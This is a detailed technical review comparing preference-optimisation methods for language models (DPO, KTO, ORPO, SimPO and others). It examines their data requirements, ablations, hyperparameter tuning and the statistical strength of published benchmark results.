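DPO and KTO need different data, so anyone comparing them first has to decide what each one trains on. The standard academic feedback datasets consisted of preference pairs, which suit DPO, so Ethayarajh and colleagues converted these pairs into labels for KTO when they introduced it in 2024.

### Turning pairs into labels

The test turned n preference pairs into 2n labelled examples by labelling the preferred answer in each pair desirable and the other undesirable. Both methods then learn from the same text, but KTO's data no longer records which answers were paired.

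The pairs don't fully support these labels, because a preference shows only that one answer is better than the other. Both may be good or both bad. In Jung and colleagues' HelpSteer2 data, about 23% of the pairs had two thumbs-down answers, and this conversion would have marked one answer in each of those pairs as desirable. An answer can also receive both labels. If people rank answer A above B and B above C, and the dataset contains both pairs, then B is undesirable in the first pair and desirable in the second. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their assumption naive and expect a more careful conversion to work better. Wrong labels should mostly hurt KTO, since DPO never uses them.

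Other researchers have adopted the same conversion. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, applies it to 61,100 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

The opposite problem arises when the data has only one answer per prompt, as in the personalisation study by Ma and colleagues. The DPO-based method in that study first has to generate a worse answer for each prompt, so its score depends on those answers as well as on DPO.

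### Win rates from 1 to 30 billion parameters

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets. A win rate of 50% means the model did as well as these targets, many of which people had written.

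When both methods followed SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

The significant wins therefore came against DPO without SFT, which is a weak baseline. Without SFT, DPO made the models give much longer answers, ramble and invent entire conversations. SFT followed by DPO is a fairer baseline, and the Llama models trained with KTO alone matched it. This suggests that KTO can skip the SFT stage, but it doesn't show that KTO produces better answers.

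The ties among the smaller models are weak evidence too. In an earlier experiment on the same models, DPO and the other alignment methods added almost nothing to SFT in models with up to 7 billion parameters. If DPO barely improves the starting model, a method that changes nothing will also match DPO.

The size of KTO's lead also depended on the judge. In a separate test with Mistral 7B, KTO had a win rate of 65.2% and DPO 60.0% when GPT-4 judged the answers, and the difference was not significant. When human annotators judged 214 answers from each model, KTO had 72.9% and DPO 62.1%, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only about two thirds of the answers.

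### The UltraFeedback result

KTO's largest reported gain was on Zephyr-β-SFT, a chat version of Mistral 7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it with each method for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table includes three modified versions of KTO as controls. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 measures the win rate of chat answers.

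| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's logarithm | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, while DPO improved on the starting model by only one point. KTO also led on BBH and AlpacaEval 2. On TydiQA it scored 5.3 points lower than DPO and fell below the starting model, a result reported in the paper's appendix but not in the main table. The three models differed by less than two points on the other two benchmarks, which test general knowledge and programming.

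All fifteen GSM8K scores in the main table are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 questions. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. KTO's lead over DPO would be 27 questions, too many for the choice of questions alone to explain. Differences of 3 or 4 points between versions of KTO, however, could easily be chance.

### What the controls rule out

The idea that binary labels might be enough came from a control that Ethayarajh and colleagues ran before they designed KTO. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, normally has the model write new answers during training and scores them with a learned reward model. The researchers' offline version instead used existing answers, with a dummy reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every other one. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it did much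 worse.

This control is evidence against the view that alignment needs a learned reward model. As with KTO, however, a tie with DPO means little at sizes where DPO hardly improved on SFT, so the tie at 13 billion parameters is the most informative. The offline version also needed adjustments, including a much wider limit on how far the model could move, and it remained sensitive to its settings. It learns from the same binary labels as KTO, which makes it a natural baseline for KTO, but the UltraFeedback comparison leaves it out.

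KTO may also have led because it received more training. The experiments used a batch size of 32. If that meant 32 single answers for KTO and 32 pairs for DPO, KTO made twice as many updates in one pass through the data. The one-answer-per-prompt control removes this advantage by keeping one randomly chosen answer from each pair. KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K, ten points above DPO, after training on half the text. It also can't have benefited from seeing two answers to the same prompt.

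Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether KTO needs equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers, leaving ten undesirable answers for every desirable one. To compensate, they raised the weight on desirable answers, $\lambda_D$, to 13.33. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs, so its advantage did not depend on balanced data or intact pairs. But the remaining undesirable answers were still the rejected halves of preference pairs, and users who press thumbs-down may object to quite different answers. DPO was also easy to beat at this model size.

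Removing the reference point $z_0$ from KTO lowered its GSM8K score by 4.0 points and its BBH score by 3.6. KTO without $z_0$ still scored 9.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, so the reference point can't explain most of KTO's lead.

The version with DPO's logarithm tells us more. It changes nothing in KTO except that it no longer ignores answers with badly wrong scores, and it scored close to DPO on all four benchmarks in the table. KTO's lead on GSM8K splits as follows:

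$$53.5 - 40.0 = \underbrace{(53.5 - 42.5)}_{\text{ignoring extreme answers}} + \underbrace{(42.5 - 40.0)}_{\text{all other differences}} = 11.0 + 2.5$$

In this one experiment, most of the gain comes from the shape of the loss, and the switch from pairs to labels adds little. A pairwise loss that also ignored extreme answers might have gained as much, but the UltraFeedback comparison doesn't include one.

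### Which side the tuning handicapped

Unless they stated otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained every method with DPO's default learning rate and optimiser so that their results would be comparable with the original DPO paper. But they say KTO works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate, and for a model with 8 billion parameters they recommend ten times the default. By their own account, the shared rate was too low for KTO, which might have scored higher with a tuned rate.

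DPO may not have been at its best either. They found that β = 0.1 suited DPO in most settings, but took its learning rate and optimiser from the original DPO paper, which predates UltraFeedback. They don't describe searching for the best DPO learning rate on this dataset. Mahadik and colleagues later showed how badly DPO settings can transfer between datasets. The gain of one point over the starting model could mean that DPO training on UltraFeedback does little for mathematics, or that this run was poorly tuned.

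KTO was also tuned more than DPO on UltraFeedback, with results for seven combinations of β and $\lambda_D$ against one setting for DPO. The extra tuning probably didn't cause KTO's gain on GSM8K, because the headline score came from its default settings. One of the other combinations scored slightly higher, at 54.0, and even the worst, at 43.0, beat DPO. On BBH, however, KTO scored 30.5 with $\lambda_D$ = 0.5, far below DPO's 44.1.

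The 13.5 points therefore measure KTO's lead when both methods use DPO's default learning rate. The experiment can't show whether the gap would grow or shrink if both methods were tuned.

### Later comparisons on the same answers

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, removed the difference in data altogether by using a paired version of KTO that trains on the same preference pairs as DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and tested the resulting models on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change in score from the starting model, in points, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

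| How the preferred answer arose | DPO, June 2024 edition | Paired KTO, June | DPO, August 2024 edition | Paired KTO, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from other models' answers | −0.74 | −2.89 | 2.85 | 1.18 |
| Chosen from the model's own answers | 0.56 | −0.51 | 2.71 | 1.13 |
| A stronger model revised the model's answer | −1.68 | 0.79 | 2.77 | 2.92 |
| A stronger model wrote a new answer | −6.94 | −5.21 | −4.40 | 0.50 |

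DPO did better on both datasets in which a judge chose between existing answers. Paired KTO did better when a stronger model had written or revised the preferred answer, although one of those leads is negligible. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that KTO makes preferred answers more probable, which helps only if they are better than what the model already writes. About 80% of the preferred UltraFeedback answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a weaker starting model such as Zephyr-β-SFT, the same answers may well have been an improvement, which would favour KTO in the 2024 experiment. However, every method here used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so KTO again trained far below the rate its inventors recommend.

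Noise in the pairs can also affect the comparison. In one dataset tested in *SeaPO* (2025), the worse answer was picked at random from the remaining candidates, so both answers in a pair could be correct. On the original data, DPO barely changed the model's average score, while KTO improved it modestly. When the worse answers contained deliberately added errors, DPO gained almost 4 points, but KTO still did better.

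Even clean pairs can cause trouble if the two answers are nearly identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes DPO failing on answers that call software tools, where the good and bad answers may differ in a single parameter value. DPO pushes the probability of the good answer up and that of the bad answer down, and these pushes largely cancel on the words the answers share. This doesn't by itself favour KTO, whose pushes on the shared words also cancel at the start of training.

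Code allows a cleaner comparison because programs either pass their tests or fail them. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, had each model write eight programs per problem and kept up to one that passed and one that failed. These became a pair for DPO and two labelled examples for KTO. The preferred program had passed its tests, so labelling it as good required no assumption. KTO's learning rate was $1 \times 10^{-6}$, twice DPO's and at the bottom of the recommended range.

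The table counts the benchmarks, out of seven, on which each method had the higher pass rate.

| Model | KTO ahead | Level | DPO ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5 | 0 | 2 |

KTO won 12 of the 28 comparisons and DPO won 8, and no gap exceeded 2.4 points. These gaps are much smaller than the 13.5 points of 2024, although these models had already had extensive training and had less room to improve.

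KTO and DPO trained on different data even though they drew on the same pool of answers. When a problem yielded only passing or only failing programs, KTO could use them and DPO could not. The Qwen models' KTO data also included reference solutions as extra good examples, whereas Nechnech and colleagues describe each DPO pair as a passing and a failing candidate. For the two smaller Qwen models, reference solutions made up about 5,000 of the roughly 11,400 KTO examples. The DeepSeek model trained without reference solutions, and the two methods tied on four of the seven benchmarks for that model.

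Some of the leads are also within the noise. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 11.6% of the LiveCodeBench problems when trained with KTO and 11.2% with DPO. When Nechnech and colleagues repeated the KTO run with three seeds, the average was 10.9%, below DPO's single result. KTO still led on HumanEval, another benchmark, but by 1.8 points instead of 2.4.

Their study was designed mainly to test a new method that labels each function in a program separately. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report an 11.5% relative improvement over KTO on the benchmark BigCodeBench Hard. The pass rate was 6.8%, compared with 6.1% for KTO, a difference of one solved problem out of 148.

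For some uses, neither method is the strongest baseline. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) found that, for both DPO and KTO, training on answers the model writes during training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed set of answers. Modifying the losses and updating the reference model during training closed this gap on fixed data, if the fixed answers were probable enough under the starting model.

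### When to use each

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is already binary, especially if there are unequal numbers of good and bad answers. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better when the data contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit. They expect KTO to do better when the pairs are noisy, as they consider most public preference datasets to be. They also say that no single loss is best everywhere.

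Part of this advice rests on a proof about people who disagree. Suppose that a share $p$ of people, more than half, prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. At its optimum, DPO sets the ratio of their probabilities to

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A|x)}{\pi_\theta(B|x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}.$$

If the reference model strongly favours B, DPO can leave B more probable even though most people prefer A. With $p$ = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the first factor is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so this happens only if B started out more than 58 times as probable as A. With $p$ = 0.51, a ratio of about 1.5 is enough. KTO with equal weights always raises A's probability relative to B's, so Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that its worst case is better than DPO's.

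The proof compares DPO's final state with the direction of KTO's updates, which makes the two methods look more different than they are. DPO also starts by raising A's score relative to B's, and it stops when the gap between the scores reflects the 60–40 split. KTO has no such stopping point, although its updates get smaller. Having no stopping point helps if the minority's votes are mistakes, but if people really disagree, KTO treats a narrow majority much like a unanimous one.

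The advice also omits how good the preferred answers are relative to the model's own, a condition that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues identified. A dataset can be noisy, which favours KTO, and also consist mostly of answers worse than the model's own, which counts against KTO. In 2024, most of UltraFeedback's preferred answers were already worse than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own, and the problem grows with stronger starting models.

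## Preference methods re-run under one protocol

KTO beat DPO in some comparisons and lost to it in others, partly because every team used its own models, data and settings. Two larger studies removed most of these differences by training many preference methods in one framework. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of eight losses separately, while Li kept every method's settings fixed and used the computing time for repeated runs instead. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, had the top score on one chat benchmark in Gorbatovski's study but came last on school mathematics in Li's.

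### ORPO and its SFT term

Most preference methods start from an SFT model. The inventors of Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) wanted to skip that stage and train a base model directly on preference pairs. ORPO has no reference model. It scores an answer by its log-odds,

$$o(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{1-p(y|x)},$$

where $p(y|x)$ is the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. The loss is

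$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w|x) \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\big(o(x,y_w) - o(x,y_l)\big).$$

The term $-\log p(y_w|x)$ is ordinary SFT on the better answer. The λ term raises the better answer's odds relative to the worse one's.

Gorbatovski and colleagues asked whether ORPO would do better with a separate SFT stage. They trained the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 and used UltraFeedback's preferred answers for SFT, so the extra stage added no new text. To keep training budgets similar, they let the one-stage version make up to two passes through the data. They ran the same test on Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), another one-stage method with the same log-odds score. The table gives win rates in percent on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, which uses harder prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 rates are length-controlled to correct for judges' tendency to favour long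 answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO in one stage, as published | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT in one stage, as published | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

The separate stage didn't help ORPO by itself. With the SFT term still in the loss, the AlpacaEval score fell slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4. It rose to 24.1 only when the term was gone as well. The likely reason is that the term duplicates something. The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability, so $-\log\sigma(o(x,y_w))$ is the same thing as $-\log p(y_w|x)$. That makes the preference part of ASFT equal to

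$$-\log p(y_w|x) - \log\big(1 - p(y_l|x)\big),$$

which already contains the SFT loss. ORPO's preference part contains it too, along with a correction that depends on both answers. The published forms therefore count SFT twice.

The revised version of ORPO roughly ties with DPO. It leads by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8, and trails by 2.2 on ArenaHard. When ORPO is used as a baseline, the choice of version matters more than these differences. A new method that scored 20 on AlpacaEval would beat ORPO as published by 5.2 points but lose to the revised version by 4.1.

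A separate SFT stage also needs little data. In a later experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data before preference training, and 10% of their 207,865 conversations was enough for every method to reach at least 95% of its full-data score. With less data, the ranking became unstable, and at 3% ASFT overtook both ORPO and SimPO.

### Tuning β for each loss

The published versions of ORPO and ASFT have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log-odds by it, so that β = 1 gives the original loss. They then searched for the best value of β.

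Tuning β had its largest effect on ASFT in a summarisation task, where a Llama model with 3 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts and GPT-4o compared the results with reference summaries. Tuning raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. The best β was 0.001, whereas the original loss implies β = 1. At β = 1, the win rate must have been near 44%, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%. ORPO gained 7.0 points on the same task. On AlpacaEval with the 8-billion-parameter model, tuning added 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

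The best β varied widely between losses. At 8 billion parameters, it was 1 for SimPO, 0.003 for DPO and 0.0003 for two other methods. A study that sets β = 0.1 for all of them uses a value ten times too small for SimPO and more than thirty times too large for DPO. The best β also varied by task. For DPO, it was 0.05 for summarisation and between 0.003 and 0.01 for the three models trained on UltraFeedback.

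### Pairwise losses against pointwise losses

With SFT stages and β values in place, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses. Four were pairwise (depending only on the gap between two answers' scores) and four were pointwise (scoring each answer separately). Every method started from a model trained on the same SFT data and then learned from the same UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, but tried only one learning rate for SimPO at 8 billion parameters and three for DPO and IPO. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios.

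| Loss | Type | Settings in the main search | ArenaHard, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 19.1 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 15.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 15.1 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 13.5 |

All four pairwise losses scored above all four pointwise ones. The confidence intervals extend nearly two points either way, so those for DPO and APO-Zero overlap, and comparing any two neighbouring methods provides little evidence. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" were unrelated to the scores, only one of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four would put all the pairwise losses on top (p = 0.014). The same complete split appeared on both AlpacaEval measures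 and again with Mistral 7B.

Unequal tuning can't explain why the pairwise losses scored higher, because the pointwise losses were tuned over more settings, 112 in total against 67. The team seems to have chosen settings by the same AlpacaEval score that it reports, which inflates the scores of the methods with the most attempts, and those were mostly pointwise. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise losses still scored higher when each method's three best settings were averaged instead of using only the best one.

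The groups also differ in other ways. Cal-DPO, for instance, is only partly pointwise, because it adds a separate target for each answer to DPO's pairwise loss. The cleanest comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, which both score answers by their log-odds. Without the SFT term, their formulas differ only in whether the loss compares the two answers or treats them separately. With each method at its own best β (0.5 for ORPO and 0.1 for ASFT), ORPO scored 7.4 points higher.

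Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to bias that belongs to a prompt. For some prompts a model scores every answer high, good or bad, and for others it scores every answer low. A pairwise loss is indifferent to this, but a pointwise loss keeps working to correct it. Take a pair with log-odds of 5 for the good answer and 2 for the bad one, and set β = 1. The model already ranks the pair correctly, and ORPO's preference loss pushes the two scores apart only gently:

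$$1 - \sigma(5 - 2) = 0.047 \text{ on each answer.}$$

ASFT pushes the good answer up with a force of $1-\sigma(5) = 0.007$ and the bad one down with a force of $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. Its push on the bad answer is almost 19 times as strong as ORPO's, although there is little left to learn about which answer is better.

The hypothesis is that this correction uses capacity the model could have used on pairs it still gets wrong. On an easy task, the model has capacity for both, so the two types of loss should tie. On a task that is very hard for the model, it can't make even the correction, so they should tie again. The results fit this account. On the easy summarisation task, seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, and a pointwise one, APO-Zero, came first with 92.6%. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback gave mixed results, and the clear split appeared only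 with the larger models.

Small controlled experiments also support the account. For the real models, though, the team infers a task's difficulty from the dataset and the model's size rather than measuring it, which makes the account easy to fit to the results after the fact. A stronger test would be to train a much larger model on UltraFeedback, since the largest one here had 8 billion parameters. If the account is right, the gap should close again.

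KTO was not among the eight losses. Its nearest relative in the table is APO-Zero, with the loss

$$L_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta r(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If both answers of a pair go into KTO with equal weights and the reference point $z_0$ is fixed at zero, KTO's two terms add up to

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta r(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the APO-Zero loss plus a constant. APO-Zero's 17.3 against DPO's 19.0 is therefore a result for KTO without its reference point. Restoring $z_0$ might change the score, but it would do little about bias that belongs to single prompts, because KTO averages $z_0$ over a whole batch. None of this says anything about KTO on feedback that was binary to begin with, where a pairwise loss can't be used at all.

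### Twenty variants at fixed settings

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on the same problems with the same optimiser and learning rate. The largest experiment covered 20 members of the DPO family (plain DPO and 19 alternatives) at 1.5 billion parameters. It ran each method with five random seeds, for 100 runs in all, and scored the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Eleven alternatives had a higher average than plain DPO and eight a lower one. The table shows the extremes, with KTO for comparison.

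| Variant | Mean score, % | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Plain DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

By the usual standard of 0.05, ORPO and DPOP beat DPO. But that standard is meant for one test, and Li ran 19. If all 19 alternatives were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

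$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%.$$

The tests aren't quite independent, since they all use the same five DPO runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every alternative looks better than it is.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. Only SimPO passes this threshold, and it's worse than DPO. Li concludes that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains and that plain DPO is good enough.

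### The smallest gain the test could detect

"Not significantly better" can mean that a method is no better or that the experiment was too small to tell. The figures in the table are enough to work out which applies here. For ORPO against DPO, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5} + \frac{0.60^2}{5}} \approx 1.05 \text{ points.}$$

Because there are so few runs, and nearly all of the noise comes from DPO's five runs, a difference has to reach about six standard errors, a gain of around 6.3 points, to pass the corrected threshold. A variant whose true advantage was 6.3 points would pass only about half the time.

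Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.0 point. That can't be right for this comparison, because even ORPO's observed gain of 4.1 points wasn't large enough to detect. If both methods varied from run to run as much as DPO did, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.0-point gain would require about 150 seeds per method.

The null result is therefore weaker than it sounds. The data are compatible with ORPO being no better than DPO, but also with it being several points better, which is a larger gain than many papers on new preference methods claim. The study does rule out a very large advantage for most variants at these settings, and SimPO did badly.

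A problem with the random seeds adds to the doubt. Li discovered after the first experiments that a default in PyTorch, the software library used for training, had kept the data in the same order whatever the seed. Supposedly separate runs were therefore identical, with a standard deviation of zero. After the fix, with three distinct runs, DPO's average at 1.5 billion parameters fell from 51.2% to 49.1%, and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. In the experiment with 20 variants, 12 ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, yet their scores varied. The paper doesn't explain how both can be true, so it isn't clear how many independent runs each average includes.

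### SimPO's settings and the change of ranking

SimPO's last place depends on two numbers. Write $\ell$ for an answer's average log-probability per token. The SimPO loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \gamma\big),$$

where γ is a margin that the better answer should win by. Dividing γ by β gives the margin in units of $\ell$. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that SimPO's inventors recommend a ratio of 0.5, which asks for the better answer to be $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ times as probable per token as the worse one. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. That is a ratio of 5, and it asks for the better answer to be $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable per token.

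Few pairs of sensible answers differ that much. The effect on training shows in the factor $1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \gamma)$, which sets how hard the loss pushes on a pair:

| Gap $\ell_w - \ell_l$ | β = 1, γ = 0.5 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With the ratio recommended for SimPO, the training pressure to separate a pair of answers fades once the model has separated them, but with Li's values it hardly fades, so training keeps forcing apart answers the model already ranks correctly. Li says the 20 variants ran with their published default settings, but the SimPO settings listed in the paper don't match that recommendation.

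Small models can do well with SimPO at better settings. In the summarisation task at 3 billion parameters, Gorbatovski and colleagues used β = 0.5, and SimPO won 91.6% of comparisons while DPO won 91.2%. The task and model family were different, so this doesn't prove that the settings caused the failure on GSM8K. Testing that with a run at the recommended ratio would have taken a few more GPU-hours, as each run at 1.5 billion parameters took less than half an hour.

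At 7 billion parameters, SimPO moved from last place to first, which Li presents as evidence that model size determines which method is best. Whether the scoring is strict or flexible about answer format matters to this comparison.

| Method, 7 billion parameters | Strict, % | Flexible, % |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

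SimPO is first under the strict rule and fourth of five under the flexible one. Li acknowledges that much of the reversal comes from formatting. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is also only about twice the standard error of one score on the 1,319 test problems. The 7-billion-parameter results predate the repair of the seeds, so each effectively comes from a single run.

At 3 billion parameters, the choice of scoring rule affects the baseline. The starting model's strict score of 10.7% is about a third of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be three times worse at school mathematics, so the strict score is a poor measure of its ability. Under the flexible rule, DPO (42.9%) and SimPO (40.6%) score below the starting model (62.9%), as does SFT.

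The 1.5-billion-parameter model may have the same problem to a lesser degree. SFT raised its score by 23 points in 14 minutes of training on one GPU, which looks more like learning how to present an answer than learning mathematics. Results on MATH, a harder set of problems, also suggest this. After the same training, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of each MATH score is about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

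### Settings borrowed from another dataset

Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days to tune eight losses on several models. Few teams with a new method will use that much compute to tune baselines, and most copy the baselines' settings from earlier papers. Whether the comparison is fair then depends on how well those settings carry over to the new experiments.

Mahadik and colleagues tested this for DPO in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with nine combinations of learning rate and β, first on a preference dataset called Dolci-Instruct-DPO and then on UltraFeedback, and scored every model on eleven benchmarks. The starting model stayed the same, so only the preference data changed. They measured the cost of borrowing by its regret:

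$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score with the borrowed settings}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}.$$

Regret is 0 if the borrowed settings are the best of the nine and 1 if they are the worst.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Regret on UltraFeedback with the settings that were best on Dolci |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 |

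Regret measures only where a setting falls between the best and the worst, so a value of 1 would mean little if all nine settings produced similar models. The comparison also covers only one pair of datasets, so it is unknown how typical the result is. The best β on Dolci was the lowest one tried, and the best learning rate on UltraFeedback was the highest, so the true optima may lie outside the grid and be even further apart.

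The best learning rate also depends on what the model is for. At 4 billion parameters, it was $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for chat benchmarks and five times as high for benchmarks with fixed answers, such as GSM8K. A baseline that its inventors tuned for one kind of test can therefore be poorly tuned for another, even on the same model and data.

### A 7.2-point lead over borrowed settings

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, took all their baseline settings from the original papers. Their method, AAO, reweights each token in the DPO loss. It targets the words that two answers share, on which DPO's updates largely cancel out. AAO measures how similar each token is to the closest token in the other answer, then gives very similar tokens a low weight and raises the weight of many of the others. A small added network learns the similarity threshold.

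Llama 3.1 8B, trained with AAO on UltraFeedback after SFT, reached a raw win rate of 40.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Li and colleagues describe this as 7.2 points above the second-best method.

That figure is the distance to SimPO, which scored 33.0%. DPO-Random, a control that gives tokens random weights, scored 34.0%, so it is the runner-up and the lead is 6.3 points. The lead also depends heavily on the measure and the model. The table gives AAO's distance to the best other method, in points.

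| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 6.3 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The length-controlled lead is below one point in every comparison. Gorbatovski and colleagues found standard errors of about 0.8 points for these scores on the same benchmark with the same 8-billion-parameter model. On the base Llama model, AAO's raw score is 11.9 points above its length-controlled score, compared with 5.6 for SimPO. Longer answers would produce that pattern, although Li and colleagues say that AAO doesn't make answers much longer.

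On MT-Bench, a third chat benchmark, AAO leads by 0.05 or less on a scale of ten. Sun and colleagues found MT-Bench too noisy to separate two training sets, although the difference was clear when the reward model that had labelled the data did the scoring. The best evidence for AAO is its lead of nine or ten points on ArenaHard, which is well beyond chance.

Such a lead shows that AAO, at its inventors' settings, beat these rivals at their published settings. That is useful to a practitioner who would have used the published settings anyway. It doesn't show that AAO is the better method, because tuning can produce a lead at least as large. On the same model and preference data, tuning β alone gained ASFT 8.3 length-controlled points. The original DPO paper is older than both Llama 3.1 and UltraFeedback, so its settings can't have been chosen for either.

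AAO had more attempts than its rivals. Li and colleagues compared six formulas for turning similarity into weights on the same benchmarks they report. Raw AlpacaEval scores ranged from 14.5% to 40.2%, and the highest-scoring formula became the method. The second-best formula scored 37.2%, still ahead of SimPO, so choosing the best formula explains only part of AAO's lead. But a rival method would probably also have improved with six attempts on the same benchmarks.

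The random-weight control avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone else's settings. It tests whether the similarity between tokens matters or whether any uneven weighting would work as well. On the base Llama model, AAO beat it by 6.3 points on raw AlpacaEval, 9.3 with length control and 15.6 on ArenaHard, so the choice of weights clearly matters. Random weights also raised DPO's raw win rate, the headline measure, from 31.3% to 34.0% while the length-controlled score fell from 22.5% to 19.1%, so part of a raw gain can evidently come from something other than better answers.

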